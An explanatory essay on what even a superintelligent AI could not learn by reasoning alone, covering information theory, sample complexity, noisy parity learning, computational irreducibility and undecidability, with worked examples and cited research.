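# What a superintelligence would still have to find out: hard-to-learn problems, intractable problems and the limits of reasoning

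## What reasoning can supply and what must be observed

A perfect reasoner could settle some questions without observing anything. For example, the definition of a prime determines that the 10,000th prime number is 104,729, and a patient person with a pencil could find it by crossing out multiples. But if a stranger mentions that their first child is a boy and their second a girl, that has no bearing on the sex of their third, which can be learned only by asking or looking.

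The second example, with siblings in place of children, comes from *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist. In the essay, the "maximum inference" of a body of data is everything that follows from it. In this example, that does not include the third sibling's sex.

This difference matters for arguments about what very capable AI could do. If the open questions in medicine or engineering are mostly like the prime, a machine that reasons well enough could answer them from facts people have already written down. If many are like the third child, the machine would also need information acquisition, which means getting new facts about the world by observing, measuring, experimenting or asking. That takes time and equipment, and researchers disagree sharply about how much it would slow such a machine.

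### Superintelligence and the unlimited reasoner

Here, "superintelligence" means an AI system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually all fields. The definition comes from *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report released in June and later revised. The report compares such a system with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using the technology of 2010. A superintelligence reliably beats that group, and does so perhaps ten times faster. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with better tools they might build a superintelligence and give it the problem. AlphaGo, DeepMind's superhuman Go program, doesn't qualify because it excels only at Go. A system that qualifies might consist of millions of copies running in parallel.

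Genewein and colleagues insist that even a system above this very high bar would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. To find the limits of its knowledge, we can imagine an unlimited reasoner, an idealised agent with as much computation as it needs but no data beyond what it starts with. Nobody could build one, but if it cannot answer a question, no real system with the same data can, however clever.

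*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) makes a similar argument. It defines a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still obeys the laws of physics, and points out that its limits also apply to anything less intelligent. The paper responds to an idea from the French mathematician Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the situation of every object at one instant. Such an intellect would know the future as clearly as the past. But Laplace gave it complete data as well as unlimited powers of analysis, and an unlimited reasoner wouldn't have that data.

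Two cautions apply. A real system escapes the unlimited reasoner's limits as soon as it gets more data: a modest chatbot with a telephone line could find out about the third child by ringing the parent. And a problem that the unlimited reasoner can solve may still be hopeless in practice. The forum essay uses the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through every city on a map. The map contains the answer, since one could try every route and keep the shortest. For 200 cities, though, there are roughly 10^372 routes. (The essay makes this sound more final than it is. Trying every route is hopeless, but cleverer methods have found provably shortest routes on far larger maps.)

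### Bits, priors and updating

The information gained from an observation is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so learning the third child's sex gives about one bit. More generally, learning that something with probability p has happened gives −log₂ p bits, so learning that an event with a chance of 1 in 8 has happened gives three.

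A small example shows how bits add up to knowledge. A conjuror has a coin that is either fair or double-headed. Before seeing any data, a reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability, called its prior, which here might be one half. Then the coin lands heads. In Bayesian updating, the reasoner multiplies each prior by the probability of heads under that hypothesis, which gives ½ × ½ = ¼ for the fair coin and ½ × 1 = ½ for the double-headed one. The reasoner then rescales the two numbers to sum to one, giving ⅓ and ⅔. Each head doubles the odds on the double-headed coin, which amounts to one bit of evidence, and a single tail would rule it out.

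| Heads in a row | Probability of a double-headed coin, from a prior of 1 in 2 | The same, from a prior of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 50.6% |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

A reasoner who thinks about one coin in a thousand is double-headed needs about ten heads in a row to reach even odds that this coin is, because each head doubles the odds and 2^10 is close to a thousand. Thinking harder between tosses doesn't reduce that number, because the calculation already makes the best possible use of the tosses.

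Each hypothesis about the coin is also a model, meaning a rule that turns known facts about a system into predictions about it. Models differ in length, which can be measured in bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A million digits of alternating 0s and 1s have a very short program, but a record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. A model is simple if its complete description is short in this sense, as with Newton's law of gravitation, which covers both apples and planets in one line.

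AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, which Genewein and colleagues treat as the upper end of the scale. It starts with every computable account of its surroundings and updates on what it observes, as the reasoner did with the coin. Its prior favours short accounts, with each extra bit of length roughly halving the starting weight. An account ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts about where the double-headed coin does in the right-hand column, and needs about ten bits of evidence to catch up. AIXI's prediction method makes the fewest mistakes of any predictor, averaged over all computable worlds with simpler ones counting for more. This sets a known limit on how efficiently anything can learn from data, at least on average. No computer can run AIXI, though programs can approximate it.

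The ceiling is only an average, so a superintelligence could learn from much less if it began with a prior that happened to suit our world. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* replies that a well-chosen prior already contains knowledge, which had to come from somewhere. Evolution supplied it to human infants over countless generations, and a designer or a training run would have to supply it to a machine. A machine could in principle get such a prior by pure luck, but the essay argues that the space of possible systems is far too large for that to be worth considering.

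### What computation cannot add to data

Information theory has a general result behind the third-child example, the data-processing inequality. Let X be the unknown, Y the data, and Z anything at all that someone computes from Y alone. Write I(X;Y) for the mutual information between X and Y: the number of bits by which seeing Y reduces, on average, the uncertainty about X. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

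Z contains no more information about X than Y does. Because Z is computed from Y, Y and Z together contain exactly as much information about X as Y alone, and they contain at least as much as Z alone. Hence I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y). This holds whether the computation is a lookup table or a century of superhuman thought. If the sexes of siblings are independent, as they very nearly are, the stranger's remark contains no information about the third child's sex, and neither does any conclusion drawn from it.

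It is easy to read too much into the inequality, because Y stands for all the information the system has. According to the forum essay, a Facebook page full of family photographs might well reveal the third sibling. An AI system that has read much of the internet starts with an enormous Y, and the inequality does not show how much that Y already reveals about X.

In *Socratic Epistemology*, the logician Jaakko Hintikka makes much the same division by studying questions. In his account, any step that brings in new information is an answer from some source, whether a witness, an instrument or nature. A logical inference needs no such source, because the inquirer can supply it. He traces the idea to Aristotle, who noticed in the question contests of Plato's Academy that a person's earlier answers make some later ones fully predictable. Hintikka also notes that real inquiry mixes the two. An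 experiment may produce a curve on graph paper, but the experimenter still has to recognise which mathematical function it is.

### What the inequality leaves open

On the classical view, the information in a statement is the set of possibilities it rules out. A valid conclusion rules out nothing that the premises hadn't already ruled out, so deduction adds no information. Working out the 10,000th prime, for example, adds nothing to the definition of a prime. This makes mathematics look pointless, a problem philosophers call the scandal of deduction. *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009) reviews the classic attempts to resolve it. Carl Hempel argued that a theorem may be "psychologically new" even though it contains no objectively new information. D'Agostino and Floridi think this avoids the problem. They point out that even in the simplest branch of logic, there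 is probably no feasible procedure for working out everything the premises contain, and it seems odd to credit someone with information they have no practical way to reach.

They propose grading deductions by depth. Some arguments go directly from premises to conclusion, and a computer can check those with little computation. Others need temporary assumptions, such as supposing that a statement is true and seeing what follows, then supposing that it is false. The more deeply an argument nests these assumptions, the more computation it takes to find, and the more informative its conclusion is in their sense.

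Finzi and colleagues approach the problem through machine learning. Their example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. It reached superhuman skill, which takes megabytes to store, yet the data-processing inequality implies that it learned nothing. They trace the paradox to the assumption in such results that the observer has unlimited computation. Only an observer like that has all of chess strategy just from knowing the rules. They make the point precise with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret key into a long string of random-looking digits. If the key has k bits and the string has n, the string contains k bits of information for an unlimited observer, but close to n bits for any observer limited to feasible computation (assuming, as cryptographers do, that secure generators exist).

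The inequality limits what anyone can learn about the world from fixed data, but people are far from that limit. A superintelligence that reasons faster and better than people could draw conclusions from published results that no one had drawn before, and these would look like discoveries to everyone else.

### Hard to learn, or too costly to compute

So reasoning can fall short in two quite different ways, and everyday life has examples of both.

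The code for a stranger's bank card is a simple model. Four digits describe it completely, and specifying one of the 10,000 possible codes takes about 13.3 bits. Once known, it is easy to use. But if the owner chose the digits at random, an unlimited reasoner is no more likely to guess them than a child is. The model is short but hard to learn because the reasoner can't get the facts that would reveal it. Short rules can also be hard to learn for other reasons.

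Now take milk poured into coffee. Physicists know the laws of fluid motion, and the laws are short. Predicting the exact pattern of swirls is another thing. The starting positions and speeds of all that liquid would take a vast description, and the calculation would still be running long after the coffee had gone cold. What is missing is a tractable model: one short enough to state and cheap enough to run that it answers the question sooner than watching the system would. Given the full starting state, an unlimited reasoner could work out the swirls. A real system, even a superintelligent one, might do better to watch the cup. (Chaos, the rapid growth of small errors, makes matters worse.)

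An experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows that the length of a rule is a poor guide to how hard its results are to predict. They used cellular automata, rows of on-off cells in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify any of them. The team took rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models quickly became as good as possible. With rule 54, they improved slowly and kept improving as they got more computation. With rule 30, they made no progress. The rule 30 result shows only that the networks failed to learn a shortcut from examples, since anyone who knows the rule can compute the last row in about 3,000 simple steps.

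It may not be obvious which kind of difficulty a problem poses. *The Structure of Opacity*, a personal essay, argues that a superintelligence would find the shortcuts that exist but could not create new ones, and that it could not always tell beforehand whether a shortcut existed.

### Six limits on a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues list six fundamental limits that would bind any superintelligence.

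| Limit | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light caps how fast signals travel. Other laws set a minimum energy for erasing information, a maximum speed for computation, and a maximum amount of information in a finite space with finite energy. |
| Real time | Experiments run at the world's own pace unless a good enough simulation can replace them. Weather, organisms, economies and societies are the examples. Large simulations take time too. |
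| Physical manipulation | Finite space and energy rule out some arrangements of matter. Building the others takes time, energy and materials. |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision limit both prediction and control. |
| Complexity theory | Some problems need infeasible amounts of computation. Often this holds only for the worst cases, and approximate answers do well in practice. |
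| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem put some answers beyond any computation. |

Unlimited computation would remove the limits set by computational complexity and by the physics of computing, but not those set by missing information or by logic. It would reduce the time spent waiting for experiments only where a simulation could replace them, and a simulation's accuracy depends on the facts used to build it.

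Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the list does not easily yield predictions about particular feats, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. They add that there may be a considerable gap between the fundamental limits and the practical ones. No known law of physics or logic forbids a cure for ageing, for example, but whether a superintelligence could find one soon depends on how much of the relevant biology is already in the existing data and how long it would take to measure the rest.

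## Simple models that are hard to learn

The length of a rule does not determine how hard it is to find. The four-digit code for a stranger's bank card takes only about 13 bits to write down, but no amount of thought will reveal it. Of two rules with exactly the same length, one may take a few dozen observations to find and the other tens of thousands.

### Measuring simplicity

Write |p| for the length of a program p in bits, and U(p) for what p prints in a programming language U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, the length of its shortest program, is then

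K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

The choice of language matters little, because a translator program of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. It is often more useful than K(x), because investigators usually know something already. If they know that a lock's combination is one of 161,700 possibilities, they can specify it with a number between 1 and 161,700, which takes log₂ 161,700 ≈ 17.3 bits.

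Most strings have no short description, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program ten bits shorter than itself. But Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin that for any formal system there is a number L such that no proof in the system can show that a specific string has complexity above L. In practice L is often no more than a few thousand bits. So producing a short program for something proves that it is simple, but nobody can prove that it is complex beyond a modest point. A biologist who has searched for a simple model of a disease for thirty years without finding one hasn't shown that none exists.

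Kolmogorov complexity also leaves out how long the program takes to run and how anyone would find it, both of which matter a great deal in practice.

### Four obstacles

A short rule can be hard or impossible to learn for four reasons. It may concern a fact so well hidden that each observation reveals almost nothing. The data may be noisy. They may be the wrong kind, so that no amount would settle the question. Or the data may be enough to determine the answer, but extracting it would take more computation than anyone has. Computer scientists call this last case a computational gap.

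An unlimited reasoner can approach all four in the same way, by Bayesian updating over every candidate rule. This removes any computational obstacle, since the reasoner can handle a list of candidates of any length. But when the fact is hidden, or the data are noisy or of the wrong kind, several candidates may still fit about equally well after the updating. The data-processing inequality implies that further thought about the same data cannot separate them.

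### A panel of switches and a lock

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, describe a light bulb that depends on only a few of the switches on a panel, say 3 out of 100. Flipping any of these 3 turns the bulb on or off, whatever the positions of the other switches, so the bulb is lit exactly when an odd number of the 3 are up. Mathematicians call this rule a parity. The observer can't touch the panel, but receives a list of examples, each giving random positions for all 100 switches and whether the bulb is lit.

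There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 switches out of 100, so the rule takes 17.3 bits to specify. Each example gives the answer to one yes-or-no question, which is at most one bit of information, so nobody can be sure of the rule with fewer than 18 examples.

Random examples come close to that minimum. Suppose the live switches are 4, 19 and 71, and consider the wrong rule 4, 19 and 80. The two rules give the same prediction for the bulb only when switches 71 and 80 are in the same position, which happens half the time. Every other wrong rule also matches the correct one half the time, even if it includes none of the live switches. Each example therefore eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules, and after m examples an average of 161,699 / 2^m are left. With 27 examples, the chance that any wrong rule is left is about 1 in 800.

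Now take a lock with 161,700 possible combinations, whose owner chose one at random. The combination also takes 17.3 bits to specify, and each try also answers a yes-or-no question. But the answer is almost certain to be no. With p = 1/161,700, the expected information from the first try is

p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) ≈ 0.0001 bit.

Someone who never repeats a combination will need about 81,000 tries on average.

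| Observations | Wrong switch rules left, on average | Wrong combinations left, if every try has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 161,699 | 161,699 |
| 1 | 80,850 | 161,698 |
| 10 | 158 | 161,689 |
| 18 | 0.6 | 161,681 |
| 27 | 0.001 | 161,672 |

Neither problem requires much computation. A laptop can check 161,700 switch rules against 27 examples in a moment, and the lock needs only a notepad for crossing off failed combinations. An unlimited reasoner would therefore need as many tries at the lock as a person who tried combinations methodically. It might need far fewer if it knew that the owner liked to use birthdays, but somebody would have had to learn that by observing the owner.

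Feedback would make the lock much easier to open. Suppose it had three dials with 55 positions each, which gives slightly more combinations, and clicked whenever a dial reached its correct position. The burglar could then set the dials one at a time and would need at most 165 tries.

### How many examples are enough

The number of observations needed to pick out the right model with a stated confidence is the sample complexity. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a framework for studying it, which Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, surveys. The learner has a set H of candidate rules, one of which is true, and receives random examples from some source. The aim is a rule that is probably approximately correct (PAC): with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same source is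 at most ε. If H is finite, the learner can choose any candidate that fits

m = (1/ε) (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

examples, where |H| is the number of candidates.

The proof is short. A rule whose error rate exceeds ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε. It fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is below |H| e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

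Since ln |H| is the description length up to a constant factor, the formula makes the number of examples roughly proportional to the length of the rule. The lock's rule is as short as the panel's but takes far more examples to learn because the number also depends on the factor 1/ε. On the panel, every wrong rule errs half the time, so an ε just below one half is enough to exclude them all. The formula then gives 38 examples for a risk of 1 in 800, compared with the exact count of 27, because the general proof uses a looser estimate. On the lock, a wrong combination gives the wrong answer on only two settings, the true combination and itself. To exclude it, ε must be below 2 in 161,700, and the formula gives about 1.5 million random tries. Trying the combinations in order takes far fewer because it avoids repeats.

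A learner that only had to be right 99% of the time could predict "it won't open" for every setting. Servedio notes that, in general, exact learning may require looking at every possible case to rule out very rare "corner cases". So the less often a short rule's answers differ from those of other possible rules, the longer it takes to learn. An approximately correct rule is of little use when the rare case is the one that matters, as it is with a lock.

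### What noise does

Suppose now that a faulty sensor misreports the bulb in a random 10% of examples. If the error rate is q, an example contains at most

1 − q log₂(1/q) − (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q))

bits about the live switches, which comes to 0.531 bits at q = 0.1. The small panel then needs at least 33 examples. At an error rate of 40%, each example contains at most 0.029 bits and the minimum rises to about 600. At 50% the reports are coin tosses, and no number of them will do. The unlimited reasoner is subject to these minimums like anyone else.

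Deliberate errors do more damage. Servedio reports a result by the computer scientists Kearns and Li that holds for almost any set of candidate rules. If an adversary can corrupt more than about 9% of the examples, no learner can reliably get its error rate below 5%, however many examples it sees and however much it computes.

Accurate examples can also be useless. If someone had taped switches 71 and 80 together so that they always matched, no number of recordings would show which one was live.

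### When the data suffice but the computation doesn't

A larger panel, with 1,000 switches of which 20 are live, has about 3 × 10^41 candidate rules. Describing one of them still takes only 138 bits, about as much as 17 characters of plain text.

Without noise, this problem has a shortcut. Each example gives a linear equation whose unknowns record which switches are live, in arithmetic that tracks only odd and even. A little over 1,000 examples give enough equations to solve by Gaussian elimination, a systematic version of the method pupils learn for simultaneous equations, in around a billion simple steps. The shortcut uses more data than necessary, since about 138 examples already contain enough information. With only a few hundred noiseless examples, an older algorithm described in *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) would take more than 10^23 steps. Chen, Shu and Zhou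 (2024), in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, list finding a fast method for so few examples as an open problem.

If the sensor misreports 10% of the examples, each example provides at most 0.531 bits of information, so the learner needs at least about 260 examples. Elimination fails because it needs every equation to be right, and the chance that 1,000 random examples are all correct is about 2 in 10^46. Brute force still works in principle. With somewhat more than 260 examples, the learner can score every candidate rule and keep the best, because the true rule fits about 90% of the examples and no wrong rule is likely to fit as well. But a machine that scored a billion billion candidates a second would need about 10^16 years.

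Chen and colleagues have a far better method, apparently still the fastest for noise in this range. It picks a subset of the switches, here 200 of the 1,000, in the hope that all 20 live ones are among them. It then picks 200 examples in the hope that the sensor got every one right, solves the equations, and tests the answer on other examples. If the test fails, it starts again. For this panel, both guesses are right in about one round in 3 × 10^23. At a million rounds a second, that would take one computer about ten billion years, or a billion computers about ten years.

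This example is out of reach in practice, though not absurdly so. With 40 live switches instead of 20, the description would grow by about 100 bits and the information floor by about 190 examples, but the number of rounds would grow by a factor of roughly 200 billion.

### Is the gap real?

Nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) gives the standard conjecture that, even with unlimited random examples, any method for finding k live switches among n takes time that grows like n raised to some constant multiple of k. A complete proof is a long way off. As Servedio explains, hardness results of this kind need assumptions at least as strong as P ≠ NP, the unproved claim that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. If P = NP, an efficient method could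 find a rule that fits the data from any reasonable set of candidates.

Researchers have proved that parities are hard to learn for certain restricted kinds of learner. One kind works only from approximate averages over many examples, as the usual ways of training neural networks largely do. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, point out that a guess predicts the bulb no better than chance unless it has exactly the right set of switches. The panel therefore gives such a learner no sign that it is getting closer, as the lock's clicks would. Ran Raz, whom Finzi and colleagues cite, proved that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of switches needs exponentially many examples to learn even noise-free parities.

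Edelman and colleagues turned the argument about averages into a budget for neural networks. Multiply the number of adjustable parameters by the number of training steps and, roughly, by the number of examples. For at least an even chance of success on every possible rule, the product must exceed about a quarter of the number of candidates, which for the large panel is around 10^41. A bigger network can make up for less data, and more data for a smaller network. (The proof assumes that small errors in training may fall in the least helpful way.)

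Experiments fit this picture. Barak and colleagues trained many types of network on panels of up to 30 switches with up to 4 live ones. Every type learned the rule under suitable settings, but the number of training steps needed rose steeply with the number of live switches. Typically the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly. During the plateau, the networks were slowly giving more weight to the live switches, though the error rate didn't show it.

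A problem can also be hard for one method and easy for another. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, studied noise-free parities, which Gaussian elimination solves quickly. A network with one more hidden unit than there are live switches can represent such a rule exactly. But they proved that a standard form of gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains most networks, makes no meaningful progress from an ordinary random start unless the number of steps is exponential in the number of live switches. A failed training run is therefore weak evidence that a problem is hard for every method.

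A superintelligence might find an algorithm for noisy parity that people have missed since at least the 1990s, and no theorem rules that out. But no algorithm could work with many fewer than 260 examples.

It might also do better to set the switches itself. The conjecture concerns examples that arrive at random. Someone who could set the switches would flip them one at a time, read the sensor about 20 times after each flip, and take the majority reading. If the sensor's errors were independent, some 20,000 readings would almost certainly reveal all 20 live switches with hardly any calculation. This experiment could replace a calculation that would outlast the Sun. Servedio describes a similar approach for a wider class of rules, those that depend in any way on just k of the inputs. Nobody knows a generally fast method for learning these rules from random examples, but a learner that can choose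 the inputs can find the relevant ones by repeatedly halving the possibilities.

### Secrets that rely on the gap

Cryptographers use noisy parity to encrypt messages. Suppose two people share a secret list of live switches, and one wants to send the other a single bit. The sender picks a few dozen random settings of the panel, works out whether the bulb would be on or off for each, and reverses about 10% of the results at random. If the bit is 1, the sender then reverses every result. The sender transmits the settings and the results. The receiver, who knows the live switches, finds that about 90% of the results are right if the bit is 0 and about 90% are wrong if it is 1. To an eavesdropper who doesn't know the live switches, the results look like coin tosses.

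Real schemes are more elaborate, and many use the general version of the problem, in which any number of switches may be live. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) notes that a small live set adds structure that makes recovery easier, so the general version is even harder. Chen and colleagues describe schemes that assume the general version remains hard when the error rate is far below 10%.

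Servedio finds the connection unsurprising, since cryptography is largely about representing information so that an observer can't learn it. The conjecture matters because a machine that could quickly learn any short rule from random examples could read messages whose secrecy relies on this rule being hard to learn.

### What a bounded observer can learn

If a rule can be short and still too hard to find, Kolmogorov complexity is a poor guide to what a real learner will learn from data. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, which depends on how much computation the learner has.

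Take a source of data X and a time limit T. Consider every program P that runs within the limit and assigns probabilities to possible data. Its total cost is

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program, and the second term is the average number of bits it takes to record the data with the program's help. Let P* be the program with the lowest total. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is their time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity thus measures the structure that the observer can put to use, and the entropy measures what still looks random. A row of alternating 0s and 1s scores low on both. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and as much entropy as there are tosses.

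For an observer limited to feasible computation, the digits from a pseudorandom generator score almost exactly like the coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that the digits' epiplexity stays close to constant, however long the string. Yet the digits have a very short description, which consists of the generator and its key. The observer may have a copy of the generator but lacks the key. Digits from a wrong key give no usable hint of how close it was, so the observer can't find the right one by gradually improving its guesses. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values. A reasoner with unlimited computation would run the generator on each of them and keep whichever key reproduced the digits.

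To estimate epiplexity, the team trained neural networks and measured how much they absorbed from the data. One experiment comes close to the computational gap. It used rows of 32 on-off cells and rule 30, the cellular automaton whose results the networks had failed to predict over 48 steps. This time the team applied the rule only four times and trained language models to predict the result with some of the starting cells hidden. The computation needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if the models were trying every way of filling the gaps and discarding those that conflicted with the cells already revealed. Measured epiplexity also rose, because the models had to learn a procedure for working backwards that the rule itself doesn't contain.

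Another experiment suggests that the best model for an observer with little compute may be longer than the best model for one with a lot. With rule 54, a network that had to predict the final row directly learned more structure as its compute increased, probably by learning how recurring patterns move and collide. A second network could write out the intermediate rows. It did worse with little compute, but past a certain point it suddenly did better, and with a much shorter model, presumably because it had found the rule and was applying it.

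With ordinary data, the team found the most epiplexity in web text, less in chess games and least in small images, where over 99% of the information was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. These figures are rough, partly because the estimates cover only programs that are neural networks, so any structure that networks don't learn counts as randomness. The quicker of the two estimation methods also usually gives values several times higher than the more rigorous one, though the two tend to rank datasets similarly.

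High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will be useful. Researchers trained chess models on the same games in two formats, with the final board position either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first made the task harder, because the model had to work out how the position arose. This format also gave higher epiplexity. The models trained on it were later better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

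The proven results are also much weaker than the measured ones. Assuming that secure cryptography is possible, Finzi and colleagues have proved that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, which is about 20 for a string of a million bits. Their estimates for text and images grow much faster, but no one has yet proved that any source of data must behave this way.

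## Systems with no tractable model

A tractable model must be short enough to write down and must run faster than the system it describes. Some systems have no such model because any accurate description of them is enormous. Others follow short rules that take too long to work through. Some questions about systems with short rules can't be answered by any general method, however long it runs. People call all three cases "intractable", but extra computation affects each differently.

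### Too many independent facts

Suppose the builder of a panel with 30 switches and a bulb tossed a coin for each possible setting of the switches to decide whether the bulb would light. The panel has 2^30 settings, a little over a billion, and an accurate model of it would almost certainly have to be about as long as a list of all the results. Someone who had tried half the settings could still only guess at the rest.

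Unlimited computation wouldn't improve the guesses, because the tosses were independent and no result contains any information about another. The only way to learn all the results is to try every setting, which takes 34 years at one setting a second. Adding one more switch doubles the number of settings and raises the time to 68 years.

Few natural systems are as lawless as this, though vocabulary comes close, since knowing the French word for "dog" doesn't help with the word for "spoon". Medicine may be partly like it. *The Structure of Opacity* cites counts in which only about 600 of some 11,000 catalogued human diseases have an approved treatment. The essay attributes much of this gap to unfinished science but argues that part of it, though nobody knows how much, is structural. Its reason is that a drug's effect is the long-run behaviour of a whole body, and researchers often have to run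 a trial to see it.

### Short rules and long computations

Rule 30, the cellular automaton whose results defeated the neural networks of Finzi and colleagues, has a very short description. A cell will be on at the next step if its left neighbour is on, or if at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is on, but not if both of these hold. From a single cell that is on, the first five steps look like this:

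```
step 0        ■
step 1       ■■■
step 2      ■■··■
step 3     ■■·■■■■
step 4    ■■··■···■
step 5   ■■·■■■■·■■■
```

The middle column of rule 30 begins on, on, off, on, on, on, and no repeating pattern turned up in its first billion entries. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who began studying cellular automata in the early 1980s, thinks the only way to find a distant entry is, in effect, to run the rule. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome in fewer steps than the process itself takes. Irreducibility was a conjecture even for rule 30, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize to anyone who could settle it.

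Rule 15, which the same networks learned quickly, has an obvious shortcut. At each step, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's previous state. An even number of reversals cancels out, so finding a cell's state after a million steps only requires reading the starting state of the cell a million places to its left.

Irreducibility means that a computation's steps can't be skipped, but a faster machine can still run them in less time. If a slow machine applied rule 30 once a second, a million steps would take it nearly twelve days, but a laptop could run the same steps in minutes. The slow machine therefore has a tractable model even if its computation is irreducible. Extra processors would help less than faster ones, because a million of them could update a whole row at once but would have to finish each row before starting the next. Natural processes are usually harder to simulate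 faster than they happen. In a cup of coffee, for example, every molecule takes part, and a computer needs many operations to follow each one.

An unlimited reasoner that knew the starting row could run the rule for as long as necessary, and the difficulty would disappear. If it didn't know the starting row, it would have to find out, and a row of a million randomly set cells takes a million bits of observation. (In chaotic systems, even tiny errors in the starting state soon spoil the forecast.)

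### Questions that no program can settle

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose someone had written a program H that always determines correctly, in a finite time, whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program p as its input. D uses H to find out whether p would stop if given its own text, and then does the opposite. If H's answer is "stops", D loops for ever; if the answer is "runs for ever", D stops. Now give D its own text. If D stops, H's answer was "runs for ever", and if D runs for ever, H's answer was "stops". H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

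Any reasoner that runs on a computer is a program, so the proof covers a superintelligence too. It could settle many individual cases, as people do, but some cases depend on deep mathematical questions. For example, a program that tests the even numbers above 2 in turn and stops at the first that isn't the sum of two primes will run for ever only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is true.

Such questions can arise in very simple systems. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110, another of the 256 elementary automata, can carry out any computation given the right starting row. So no program can decide, for every starting row, whether a particular pattern will ever appear. The question becomes decidable with a time limit, because a program can run the rule for, say, a billion steps and check whether the pattern appears.

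A fixed memory, which every real machine has, also makes the halting problem decidable in principle. A machine with 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, and once it returns to an earlier state it will repeat the same loop for ever. An observer could therefore learn whether it stops by following it for at most 2^300 steps. That is about 2 × 10^90 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the computation would be impractically long.

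### What "unlimited" means

So far, unlimited computation has meant any finite number of steps. A reasoner with that much power can run a program for as long as it likes, and will eventually find out if the program stops. If the program never stops, the reasoner may wait forever unless it finds a proof of this.

A reasoner that completed infinitely many steps and then looked at the result could solve the halting problem for ordinary programs. But programs that could consult this reasoner would have their own halting problem, and Turing's argument would show that the reasoner couldn't solve it.

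| Problem | With any finite amount of computation | With infinitely many steps |
|---|---|---|
| A panel wired by a billion coin tosses | Known only for settings someone has tried | No change |
| Rule 30 after a trillion steps, from a known start | Solvable | Solvable |
| Whether an ordinary program ever stops | Solvable if it stops, or if the reasoner finds a proof that it won't | Solvable |

The boundary between problems that are hard to learn and problems with no tractable model therefore depends on what "unlimited" means. A reasoner that can use any finite amount of computation could learn the random panel, though there would be a great deal to learn, and could run rule 30 for any given number of steps. It would still lack a general method only for questions that set no limit on the number of steps. For a laptop, however, running rule 30 for a trillion steps is intractable.

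AIXI, the ideal agent that weighs every computable account of its surroundings, cannot be run with any finite amount of computation. Some of the programs for those accounts never finish producing a prediction, and no computer can identify all the ones that don't. Genewein and colleagues mention a computable version that uses a "speed prior", which favours programs that run quickly, but it is still impractical.

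### Proving that there is no shortcut

It is hard to know which problems really lack a tractable model, because Chaitin's theorem rules out a general way of proving that a system has no shorter description. Proving that there is no faster way to predict a system is no easier. *The Structure of Opacity* cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, from the text of an arbitrary program, any non-trivial property of what that program computes. The essay concludes that "no shortcut known" usually means only that nobody has found a shortcut, and that one may still exist.

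Proofs do exist for particular problems, but they usually cover only a restricted set of methods. Sorting a shuffled pack of 52 cards by comparing two at a time takes at least 226 comparisons in the worst case, because there are 52! possible orders, each comparison gives at most one bit of information, and log₂ 52! is about 225.6. Putting each card straight into one of 52 labelled slots takes no comparisons between cards, so the proof doesn't cover that method.

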